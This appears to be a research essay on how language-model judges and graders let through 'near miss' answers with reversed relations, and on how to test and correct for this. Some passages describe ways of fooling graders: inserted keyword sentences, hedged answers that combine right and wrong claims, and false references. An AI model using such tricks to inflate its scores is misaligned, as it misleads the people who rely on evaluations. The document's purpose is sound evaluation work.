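Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes from each of the seven sets with ordered scales, 84 in all, and compared them with the three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. The expected rate is high because it already allows for shared habits, such as scoring everything low. The language models also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident mistakes, compared with 47.9% expected.

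More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident mistakes. Taking the median of several judges' verdicts was also never significantly more accurate than using the best single judge.

In some of these mistakes, the judges may have agreed on a defensible answer. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The criteria also didn't test relations separately. Still, a second model may not catch the near misses the first one accepts. Anyone planning to use two judges can test this by running both on answers with known relation errors and counting how many both accept.

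### Why judges might accept near misses

Word overlap has been tested more directly than the other explanations. Yu and colleagues took passages that people and models had both rated irrelevant and added one sentence at the start of each. For the search "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence answered the question without using its words, saying that these orange fish get bigger throughout their lives. Another put "goldfish" and "grow" into a meaningless sentence about grouping words. The third just repeated the search.

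Adding the meaningless sentence raised some models' ratings. Gemma-3-4B rated the meaningless version about as highly as the real answer, and it gave most of the irrelevant passages the top score when the added sentence was the search query itself. Qwen-3-8B usually still gave the meaningless version a 0. Word overlap can fool a small judge, but the difference between the two models suggests that better models may resist it.

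Overlap with the question could also help near misses more than entity errors, even when both overlap equally with the reference answer. For the question "How does vitamin K affect warfarin?", the near miss "vitamin K strengthens warfarin" repeats both names, while the entity error "vitamin C counteracts warfarin" repeats only one. For the question "Which vitamin counteracts warfarin?", the entity error overlaps more because it also repeats the verb. A judge misled by overlap should therefore accept more near misses on questions like the first than on questions like the second, which would be easy to test.

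A second explanation is that training chat models to give responses people like makes them reluctant to call an answer wrong. This would fit the high values of P+ in Thakur and colleagues' results, but it fits poorly with the low essay scores, since those judges are commercial models too. The explanation remains untested, because none of these studies compared the same model as a judge before and after such training. Even if true, it would lead judges to accept more wrong answers of every kind, so it wouldn't explain why they accept near misses in particular.

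Judges may also not know the right relation. This must matter when the reference is just "vitamin K" and the answer adds a claim about what the vitamin does. The judge then has to know the pharmacology or admit that it can't tell, which models aren't good at. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked five models multiple-choice questions about Korean fire-safety law while withholding a document needed to answer them. The right choice was that the information was insufficient, but GPT-4o chose something else 28% of the time, and the other four models did so 46% to 57% of the time.

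More knowledge may not fix this. After Chae and colleagues trained two of the models further on legal texts, the models answered more accurately when they had all the documents but became worse at recognising that one was missing. These models were answering questions rather than grading answers, but a judge with an incomplete reference faces a similar choice.

Missing knowledge can't explain everything, though. Thakur and colleagues' judges were given the full reference answer and still accepted "Edward" for "Edward VI". In the biology study, a small model trained on students' answers matched the expert's grading of partly correct work more closely than GPT-5.2 did, though it surely had less knowledge of biology. More examples also helped GPT-4o. On answers that met four to six criteria, it disagreed with the expert on 3.0 to 3.5 criteria when given two examples per criterion, and on 2.2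 to 2.8 when given ten. Such examples mainly show a judge how the expert applies the criteria.

That points to loose criteria, which I find the most convincing of the four explanations. One of the prompts in the biology study told the judge to score 1 if the answer contained any reference to "changes in the rate or amount of energy or ATP production". Under a literal reading, a student who writes that carbon monoxide speeds up energy production gets the point. The examples in the prompt may have steered the judge away from that reading, but the instruction itself doesn't specify the direction of the change.

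One of Kyriazi and colleagues' rubrics has a similar gap. It gives 0.25 to an incomplete or partly off-topic answer that contains at least one correct point, and 0 to an answer that is wrong or has very serious factual errors. The answer "Vitamin K strengthens warfarin" is correct that vitamin K affects warfarin but makes a serious error by reversing the effect, so a judge could justify either score.

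Loose criteria can also make a judge too harsh. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that their judges gave low scores because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out, such as how good an essay must be to reach the top level. This would help explain why some judges are too generous and others too strict. Telling a judge to be stricter is therefore a poor remedy for near misses, because it may also lower the scores of correct answers. A criterion can target the error itself, for example by requiring the answer to say that vitamin K weakens warfarin.

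## What a judge should be shown and told

Besides tightening the criteria, a developer can give the judge more information, such as a reference answer, the source behind the answer or a list of known mistakes. Researchers have measured how much several of these help, but mostly on wrong answers in general rather than on near misses.

### A reference answer

A judge without a reference has to know the right answer already. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when it doesn't. Finance professionals wrote 160 of the test questions, with full worked answers, and another 40 maths and reasoning questions came from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong, so a near miss got no credit.

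The researchers then measured how well five judges agreed with the experts. The table gives the kappa for GPT-4o when it marked one answer at a time.

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

On questions it had got wrong, GPT-4o agreed with the experts only slightly more than chance unless it had an expert's answer. The other four judges followed the same pattern, as did GPT-4o when it had to pick the correct one of two answers. In that task, its kappa on the questions it had got wrong was 0.30 with no reference, 0.16 with its own answer as the reference and 0.83 with the expert's. The quality of the reference could also matter more than the choice of judge, since the small model Qwen 2.5 7B graded better with expert answers than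 GPT-4o did without them.

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) also found that models could judge accurately with a reference even on questions they had first answered wrongly. Current models would get fewer of the questions wrong than these older judges did. But a judge that mistakenly treats vitamin K as strengthening warfarin will still accept the near miss and reject the correct answer, however capable it is otherwise.

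Judges without a reference also tend to give wrong answers too much credit. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) found this with judges working in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though changes that large weren't typical. The changes generally agreed with a sample of human judgements. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references before relying on a judge that won't have them.

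*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar tendency in 12 judges that rated responses one at a time. Their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to most responses looking strong in isolation. A fluent paragraph with the false claim that vitamin K strengthens warfarin would also look strong in isolation.

### When the reference is wrong or the judge ignores it

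A reference answer helps a judge only if it is correct. Of the 40 benchmark questions that Krumdick and colleagues reused, 15 had a GPT-4-written reference that was wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. They corrected these, then tested the effect of deliberately wrong references. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa across the five judges was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. A reference taken from an unrelated question did not lower kappa, which was 0.50.

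A model can draft the references, though, if someone who knows the subject checks them. References that GPT-4o wrote and experts confirmed as correct gave a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for references that experts wrote. For a question about a relation, the checker should check the verb most carefully, because a reference that reverses the relation would make the judge accept near misses and reject correct answers.

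A judge may also overrule a reference it disagrees with. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and told 13 judges to grade against them. Each reference came with one answer that matched it and one that didn't, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%. The table shows accuracy on science questions when the false reference was a random answer of the same general type.

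| Judge | Correct reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the false reference. In a case from another question set, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge decided the reference was wrong, since the enemy is Shere Khan, and rejected an answer that matched the reference.

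The opposite mistake matters more for near misses, because the judge accepts an answer that contradicts the reference. When the reference was false but plausible, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what makes up Iceland, GPT-5 accepted 3.6% of the answers that contradicted it, GPT-4o 6.3%, Llama-3.3-70B 36.5% and Qwen-2.5-72B 59.2%. Those answers were true, so accepting them was partly defensible. But a judge that has learned something false about a drug could, in the same way, accept a wrong answer that contradicts a correct reference.

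Lee and colleagues changed entities rather than relations, so their figures don't measure how often judges override the relation stated in a reference. GPT-5's results suggest that stronger models have largely stopped ignoring references. Developers who use small, cheap judges have more reason to check whether their judges follow the reference.

If the reference is only a name, such as "vitamin K", a judge that follows it faithfully still can't use it to detect a false clause added to that name. Krumdick and colleagues' finance references avoided this problem because they included the reasoning as well as the final answer.

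### The source behind the answer

A source document can supply a relation that a short reference leaves out. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much this helps by running the same judges with and without the material that an answer was supposed to respect.

In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A chatbot replied that the passages it had found didn't give enough information. A judge that saw only this reply passed it all three times. When the judge could also read the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

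Kumar and colleagues ran a larger test on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so 0.5 is chance. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive judge, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it still scored far below every judge that had it.

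A judge needs the right source and has to be able to find the relevant part of it. In a test on answers to users' questions, the judge raised 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the true source and 20.9 with a source that belonged to a different question. Long documents helped little, raising balanced accuracy on summaries of long texts only from 0.689 to 0.700. In another test, a judge given only the three sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the source, found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. For the warfarin question, a sentence or two on how vitamin K changes the INR should help the judge more than a whole pharmacology chapter.

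Giving a judge a reference answer as well as the source can make its judgments worse. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the news summaries that Pagnoni and colleagues had annotated, where each article also had a human-written summary.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
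| The reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Both | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The reference summary made the judge flag more correct sentences as errors, probably because two good summaries of an article can include different facts. A sentence that the reference leaves out looks unsupported, even if the article supports it. The reference didn't make the judge miss errors.

On questions with a single right answer, a reference did help. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and the answer, 0.852 with the source added, and 0.919 with the reference instead of the source. Kumar and colleagues point out that part of this advantage arises because a correct answer repeats the reference, which makes it easy to accept. They consider the share of wrong answers caught a fairer comparison, and on that measure the reference was only slightly ahead, at 88.2% against 85.0%.

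"How does vitamin K affect warfarin?" has one right answer, so a reference should help there too. But a near miss repeats most of the reference, and a judge that relies on that overlap could accept it. Kumar and colleagues didn't report near misses separately, so their results don't show whether this happens. A long explanation of how to eat while taking warfarin is more like a news summary, because many different explanations would be correct. A judge that compares them with one reference may mark down true statements.

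Kumar and colleagues' judges were too harsh without a source, while Chalamalasetti and Vajjala's were too generous without a reference. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Kumar and colleagues asked the judge to list defects, told it which kinds to look for and often counted a defect if any of three runs reported it. A judge asked for defects will tend to find some, so it still needs to be told what the right relation is.

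### Feedback from a judge that can't see the task

Some systems send the judge's comments back to the model, which revises its answer. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to requests with checkable constraints, such as a word limit. A program, rather than another judge, counted how many constraints the responses met.

| Feedback to the model | Constraints met afterwards |
|---|---|
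| Before any revision | 84% |
| Comments from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no comments | 87% |
| Comments from a judge that also saw the full request | 88% |
| The program's own list of failures | 90% |

The judge that saw only the response did harm mainly by making false complaints. After its comments, the model fixed 90 violated constraints and broke 331 that it had already met. When the researchers only told the model to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56.

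Few developers would hide the whole request from a judge, but many judges don't see the separate instructions a company gives its chatbot. In a smaller test of that situation, the judge saw the user's request without the constraints, and its comments still caused an 8-point drop in the share of constraints met.

Mistaken feedback from a judge could also turn correct answers into near misses. If an answer correctly says that vitamin K weakens warfarin and the judge objects, the model may change the verb. On factual questions, comments from a judge without the source cut the share of correct answers from 77% to 73%. Simply telling the model to revise cut it to 74%. The judge's comments weren't clearly worse than that, so much of the damage may have come from asking the model to change its answer at all.

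### What the instructions reward

A prompt can let near misses through even when the judge follows it perfectly. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used GPT-4o to grade long, chatty answers. Their prompt told it to mark an answer correct if any part agreed with the correct answer, and incorrect only if the answer matched the one known wrong answer it was given or directly contradicted the correct one.

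If the correct answer in this prompt is "vitamin K" and the known wrong answer is "vitamin C", the response "vitamin K, which strengthens warfarin" passes because it contains the right name and nothing that contradicts the correct answer. If the correct answer is instead "vitamin K counteracts warfarin", the same response meets the conditions for both passing and failing, because part of it agrees with the correct answer and part contradicts it. The prompt doesn't say which condition takes priority.

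When asked which North African country Yves Saint Laurent was born in, one of the graded models correctly said Algeria, then added that his family moved to France when he was six months old. In fact, he grew up in Algeria and left for Paris as a teenager. A judge that needs only one matching part could accept this answer without checking the second claim.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked their judge against two human raters on 235 answers. The judge agreed with one rater 90.2% of the time and with the other 86.0%, while the two raters agreed with each other 95.7% of the time. But the raters applied the same criteria as the judge, so these agreement rates can't show whether near misses are accepted under those criteria.

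Thakur and colleagues gave their human graders a stricter rule, which allowed extra information only if it was neither wrong nor in conflict with the rest of the answer. Under that rule, the false clauses about warfarin and Saint Laurent's childhood would each make an answer incorrect, but a true detail would not.

The prompt needs to require the correct statement as well as forbid false ones. Suppose the only rule is to fail any answer that makes a false claim about vitamin K, and a student writes about vitamin C alone. The answer makes no claims about vitamin K, so a judge that applies the rule literally could note that the student discussed the wrong vitamin and still pass the answer.

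Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SubtleMemory*, gave their judge more help. *SubtleMemory* tests whether AI assistants can keep related facts from earlier conversations apart. For each question, the judge received the underlying facts, a set of correct answers, a set of wrong ones and guidelines for the kind of relationship between the facts. One question asked for the symbol flowers of three Korean cities:

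| City | Correct answer | Listed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Busan | camellia | camellia |
| Incheon | rose | pear flower |
| Ulsan | pear flower | rose |

The wrong answer contains every correct name but pairs two of them with the wrong cities. A judge that only checks whether the names appear would accept it. Showing the judge this example warns it about the swap.

Wang and colleagues' judge reached a kappa of 0.963 on 225 answers that people had also graded. That is very high, but they used a strong model and didn't report a score without the list of wrong answers, so the list may have helped a lot or hardly at all.

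They used a language model to write many of the wrong answers, asking for plausible ones with faults such as a wrong condition or direction. A further check removed any that were actually correct. Anyone who copies the method should keep that check, because a correct answer listed as wrong would cause false rejections.

### The form of the answer

A developer who also controls the question can make the answer easier to judge. Some of Wang and colleagues' tasks ask the assistant to fill in a form, because fixed fields show what each part of the answer must contain. For the warfarin question, the form could have one field for the vitamin and another for its effect, with "stronger" and "weaker" as the choices. A program could then grade both fields without a judge.

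However, the form encourages guessing, as does splitting an exam question in two. It also can't show whether the model would get the relation right in an ordinary conversation, where a patient would read the answer. To test that, the judge has to grade free text.

### A worked prompt

This prompt is for free-text answers to "Which vitamin affects warfarin, and how?"

> Grade a student's answer to this question: Which vitamin affects warfarin, and how?
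>
> Correct answer: Vitamin K makes warfarin weaker. Eating more vitamin K lowers the INR, and eating less raises it.
>
> Accept other wordings with the same meaning, such as "counteracts" or "partly reverses". Ignore extra details that don't concern the effect.
>
> These claims about the effect are wrong:
>
> - Vitamin K makes warfarin stronger.
> - Eating more vitamin K raises the INR or makes bleeding more likely.
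> - Someone whose INR is too high should eat less vitamin K.
>
> Grade against the correct answer above, even if you remember the facts differently.
>
> 1. Copy the student's words about what the vitamin does to warfarin, the INR, bleeding or clotting. If there are none, write "none".
> 2. Effect: write "weaker", "stronger", "both" or "not stated". Write "both" if different parts of the answer imply opposite effects.
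> 3. Vitamin: write "K", "other" or "not stated".

The judge gives only two verdicts. A program converts them into a label, and the developer decides separately how much credit each label earns.

| Student's answer | Effect | Vitamin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin K counteracts warfarin | weaker | K | correct |
| Vitamin K strengthens warfarin | stronger | K | near miss |
| Vitamin K counteracts warfarin, so eat less of it if your INR is too high | both | K | near miss |
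| Vitamin C counteracts warfarin | weaker | other | entity error |
| Vitamin K and warfarin interact | not stated | K | vague |

The third answer is the reason to list wrong claims about diet and the INR. It uses the right verb, but its advice would make sense only if vitamin K strengthened the drug.

Nobody has tested this prompt as a whole, and the evidence for its parts varies. Including the full reference has the best support, from Krumdick and colleagues' experts and Kumar and colleagues' single-answer questions. Lee and colleagues tested an instruction much like this prompt's instruction to grade against the correct answer. On the science questions, it reduced the accuracy GPT-4o lost when given random false references from 48.7 to 34.1 points, so it helps but doesn't guarantee that a judge will comply.

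Spelling out what counts as an error has a more limited benefit. When Kumar and colleagues gave their judge explicit requirements, it made about 3.6 fewer false complaints per error-free answer but didn't find more errors. The list of wrong claims might help more because it describes the error itself, but *SubtleMemory* has no comparison to show this. The wrong claims have their own heading, separate from the accepted wordings, as in a mark scheme for human markers.

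Having the judge copy the student's words is meant to make it attend to the verb. In the closest test, Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite one for each complaint. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found only slightly fewer real errors. But their judge cited the source rather than quoting the student's answer.

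The advice to ask about the effect before the vitamin is based only on reasoning. A language model writes its verdicts in order, and each one can influence the next. A judge that has just written "K" may be more likely to approve the rest of the answer, as an examiner might be after spotting the expected name. Running the prompt with steps 2 and 3 in both orders would show whether the order matters.

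The prompt also has the judge give a short quotation instead of open-ended reasoning, because the evidence on reasoning is mixed. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o reason before its verdict on the science questions, plausible false references lowered its accuracy by 17.8 points instead of 22.0, but random ones lowered it by 66.2 points instead of 48.7. In the cases they inspected, the added reasoning contained arguments that the reference was wrong.

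## How to measure the near misses a grader lets through

A developer can check a grader by having people grade the same answers and counting how often the two agree. The grader can do very well on that check while accepting most near misses. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Kind of answer | Answers | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 700 | 100% |
| Entity error | 240 | 4.8 | 2% |
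| Near miss | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| All | 1,000 | 743.8 | 74.4% |

The grader is wrong about 43.8 answers on average, so it agrees with the truth 95.6% of the time. It reports an accuracy of 74.4% when the true accuracy is 70%, and its overall false acceptance rate is 14.6% of the 300 wrong answers. You can't tell from these figures that it accepts two out of three near misses.

Correcting for chance agreement doesn't help. The invented grader's kappa is 0.89, because only 6% of the answers it grades are near misses, and they barely affect any figure calculated over the whole set. Kappa is still worth reporting alongside raw agreement, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) recommend in *Reliability without Validity*, which tested 21 judges. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, they found that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48.

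### The matched-pair test

To measure the 65% directly, a developer can plant the errors:

1. Collect correct answers to the kind of question the grader will face.
2. Copy each answer and plant one relation error in the copy. Make another copy with one entity error. Keep the length and style the same.
3. Make a third copy with a harmless change of wording.
4. Ask people who know the subject to check every copy, without telling them which kind it is.
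5. Give the grader one answer at a time, in random order, with its usual prompt and reference.
6. Compare the share of relation errors it accepts with the share of entity errors, and check that it still accepts the originals and the harmless copies.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Vitamin K counteracts warfarin, so keep your intake steady |
| Relation error | Vitamin K strengthens warfarin, so keep your intake steady |
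| Entity error | Vitamin B12 counteracts warfarin, so keep your intake steady |
| Harmless change | Vitamin K works against warfarin, so keep your intake steady |

The closest published test is *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They edited scientific claims to overstate the evidence, for example by deleting a hedge such as "may", and also made harmless edits, such as reordering clauses. Seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning, and on only 21.0% of the deleted hedges. Deleting a hedge is similar to the relation error because it leaves every entity in place and changes how strongly the claim states the relation. But it is subtler than reversing a verb, which judges would probably catch more often.

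The harmless copies and originals matter because a grader that rejects everything would catch every planted error. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 errors in records of AI agents working with simulated patient files. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records. When the planted error didn't change the final answer, they flagged the faulty records no more often than the correct ones. Ghafouri therefore subtracts the share of correct originals flagged from the share of faulty copies flagged. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, uses a stricter measure. It counts an error as caught only if the judge flags the faulty step and passes the same step without the error. By that measure, its four judges caught at most about a third of the conceptual errors.

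Ghafouri's results also show that an average can hide large differences between types of error. With the full record, the judges flagged 84% of all errors. They flagged 98% of the cases where the agent used the wrong patient's file and 95% of those with a wrong code for a test, drug or referral, but only 49% of those where the agent misreported a clinical value. The wrong files and codes are entity errors, and the misreported values are mostly wrong quantities rather than wrong relations, so the gap isn't direct evidence about near misses.

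A judge's explanations are worth keeping along with its verdicts, because they can show whether it noticed an error it let through. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that judges gave for passing a record, and nine acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the patient's file. Tighter criteria might fix such cases, but they won't help a judge that never noticed the error.

People need to check the copies because edits often fail. Chen and colleagues' three annotators confirmed only 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the meaning. Some edits meant to be harmless failed too. A model asked to pad sentences kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. Three rewrites of its instructions didn't stop this, but a program that searched for such phrases mostly did. In the warfarin example, a checker should reject "vitamin C counteracts warfarin" as an example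 of an entity error, because the medical literature conflicts on whether it does.

A program can also make the edits. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) used one to plant errors in 720 maths solutions, so no language model wrote the faulty text. A program can swap "counteracts" for "strengthens" just as easily, which avoids the risk that a judge recognises a model's writing style instead of the error.

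### How many answers the test needs

For a rate *p* measured on *n* answers, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Estimating a 65% rate to within ten percentage points therefore takes

1.96² × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.1² ≈ 87 near misses.

In the invented set, only 6% of the answers are near misses, so a developer who draws answers at random needs people to grade roughly 1,450 of them to find 87. Planting the errors instead takes 87 edits and someone to check them.

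When the gap is this wide, the same number of entity errors is enough for comparison. If the grader accepts none of 87, its true acceptance rate for them is probably below 3.5%. An 80% chance of detecting a smaller gap, such as 15% versus 25%, requires about 250 answers of each type.

These sample sizes assume the answers are independent. Ten edited answers about warfarin are not independent, because a judge that has the pharmacology backwards will probably misgrade all ten. Using many questions with one or two copies of each is better. Ghafouri allowed for this by treating all the records from one task as a group when calculating margins of error.

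### Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

A developer who knows how often a grader errs can try to correct the accuracy it reports. Let *x* be the true share of correct answers, *s* the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The total share it accepts is then

*q* = *sx* + *f*(1 − *x*),

and solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

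*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The formula works on the invented set, where *q* = 0.744, *s* = 1 and *f* = 0.146 give a corrected accuracy of 0.598/0.854, or 70%.

Now suppose the developer uses the same grader and correction for a second model, B, which is right equally often but makes a different mix of mistakes.

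| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 700 |
| Entity errors | 240 | 120 |
| Near misses | 60 | 180 |
| Accuracy reported by the grader | 74.4% | 81.9% |
| Accuracy after correction with A's rates | 70.0% | 78.9% |
| True accuracy | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The correction makes the comparison worse by raising B's apparent lead from 7.6 points to 8.9. It assumes that the grader accepts 14.6% of B's wrong answers, the same share as for A, but the grader accepts 39.8% of them because most are near misses.

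Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a larger failure with real answers. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. But when Fiedler corrected both models' scores with shared error rates, Gemma came out 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with another. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Fiedler didn't sort the wrong answers by type, so near misses may or may not explain the difference.

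Researchers who use the correction sometimes acknowledge this weakness. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of peer-review comments, used them to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, and listed the assumption of constant rates as a limitation.

The correction also can't recover errors that a grader never flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents in which the judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. If a grader accepts everything, *q* is 1, and the formula gives an accuracy of at least 100% for any *s* above *f*.

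### Separate rates for each kind of error

One remedy is to measure *f* separately on each model's wrong answers. For model B, *f* = 0.398 gives the correct accuracy of 70%. This takes more human grading, and it may not be enough if the judge is poor. In Fiedler's biology test, separate rates for each model removed the confident wrong result, but with one judge the 95% interval for Gemma's lead ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, PPI++, starts from human grades for a sample of each model's answers and uses the judge only to adjust them. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

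The matched-pair test offers a second remedy, because it gives a separate rate for each type of error. People then only need to sort a sample of model B's wrong answers by type. If 40% are entity errors and 60% are near misses, then

*f* = 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.398.

This works only if the grader treats planted errors much as it treats B's own.

A third option is to have the judge label the type of error, as the warfarin prompt does. Suppose it gives every error it catches the right label and never rejects a correct answer. It catches 35% of near misses, so it reports 63 for model B, and dividing by 0.35 gives the true count of 180. It catches 98% of entity errors, so it reports 117.6, and dividing by 0.98 gives 120. The remaining 700 answers are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of this correction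 that also allows for wrong labels.

The third option depends on a precise estimate of the 35% catch rate. If the developer knows only that the judge catches between 25% and 45% of near misses, the 63 reports could come from anywhere between 140 and 252 near misses.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues also suggest correcting separately within groups, such as short and long answers. Grouping by length works because anyone can see how long an answer is, but grouping by error type doesn't work directly, since a grader has to know an answer is wrong before labeling it a near miss.

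### When a corrected judge beats human graders

Measuring a judge's error rates takes human grades, which a developer could instead use to score the answers directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (ICML 2026) compared these two uses of a fixed number of human grades. In the first, people grade a random sample of answers, and the developer reports the share that are correct. In the second, the developer uses the human grades to measure the judge's error rates, runs the judge on a very large set of answers and corrects the result for those errors. The better choice is the one whose estimate varies less from sample to sample.

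By the paper's formula, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers needs an accuracy above about 85% to win, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. At 90% accuracy, it wins when the true share of correct answers is between about 17% and 83%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test, so whether a judge is good enough depends partly on the task.

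The invented grader would easily qualify on model A. With 200 human grades, human grading alone estimates A's accuracy to within about 6 points, and the corrected judge to within about 3. But if the developer reuses A's error rates for model B, the 95% interval for B's accuracy runs from about 76% to 82%, when the true figure is 70%. Human grading alone would be less precise but centred on the right number. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' method stays accurate when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, but a new mix of errors changes those rates.

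### Planted errors and natural ones

A grader may catch planted errors more easily than the ones models make themselves. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers it has little confidence in. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. The system withheld 70% to 100% of these faulty answers, depending on the kind of error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced itself. It also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers, so it was poor at telling right from wrong, which the test with planted errors did not show.

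One possible reason is that models make natural errors on questions that are hard for them, and these may be hard for a judge too. A model that writes "vitamin K strengthens warfarin" may have learned the relation backwards, and a similar judge may have made the same mistake. A planted reversal, however, can involve a fact that every judge has learned correctly.

Planting an error can also make an answer contradict itself. If a tester changes "counteracts" to "strengthens" in a long answer, a later sentence may still advise a patient with a high INR to eat more spinach. A judge might catch the error because the two sentences conflict, or give credit because the advice is right. Ghafouri handled a similar problem by updating the final answer to match an altered value. For near misses, the tester could change every sentence that depends on the relation and report those answers separately, because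 they contain more than one edit.

The best check is a set of natural errors. For *OptArgus* (2026), a system that looks for errors in mathematical models of planning problems, experts reviewed 6,292 outputs from 13 language models in addition to a planted set. Few developers can review that many, but a much smaller set is still useful. In the invented set, finding 30 natural near misses would take about 500 random answers. Those 30 are enough to estimate a 65% rate to within 17 points, which would show whether the planted rate is badly wrong.

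### Verdicts that are repeatably wrong

Norman and colleagues show that running a judge several times on the same answers, as some developers do, isn't enough to test it. Their most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 for agreement with itself, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also had it compare pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time, but Qwen 3 8B chose the same position about 69% of the time.

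Near misses could produce the same pattern. A judge that checks only for the name will accept a near miss on every run, so taking the majority of five verdicts won't catch the error. Norman and colleagues also recommend swapping the order of answers and using at least two benchmarks, but neither check separates wrong answers by type.

### Answers written to collect marks

Some students who aren't sure of an answer write down several and hope the grader rewards the right one. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, tested this tactic on ACTA, a program that grades medical students' short answers by finding the most similar answer that a person has already graded. ACTA was almost as accurate as human graders on real answers. The researchers then gave it 584 artificial answers that each combined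 a correct response with a plausible wrong one. The exam's rules count such answers as wrong, but ACTA accepted 43.5% of them. An earlier study they cite found a rate of 57% for a similar system.

Training ACTA on examples of these mixed answers cut the rate to 4.1%. Training it only on two other tricks, copying words from the question and summarising the case, still cut the rate to 6.7%. Without special training, GPT-4 accepted 1% of a sample of 100 mixed answers. But it accepted 11% of the answers made of words copied from the question, compared with 6.1% for ACTA before the extra training. The trick that worked best on one grader worked worst on the other, so a developer has to test each grader separately.

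Most of these answers probably paired a right diagnosis with a wrong one, which makes them closer to entity errors than to near misses. A student can hedge about a relation in the same way, by writing that vitamin K "counteracts warfarin and can also boost its effect". The matched-pair test can include such answers as a separate type, with their own acceptance rate. A sample of ordinary answers may contain few of them, because people have more reason to write them once they know how the grader works.

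## How reward models score near misses

A reward model has no pass mark, so the relevant measure is the gap between its scores for a correct answer and a near miss to the same question. If the gap is large, the correct answer scores higher in almost any comparison. If it is close to zero, a difference in length or tone can give the near miss the higher score.

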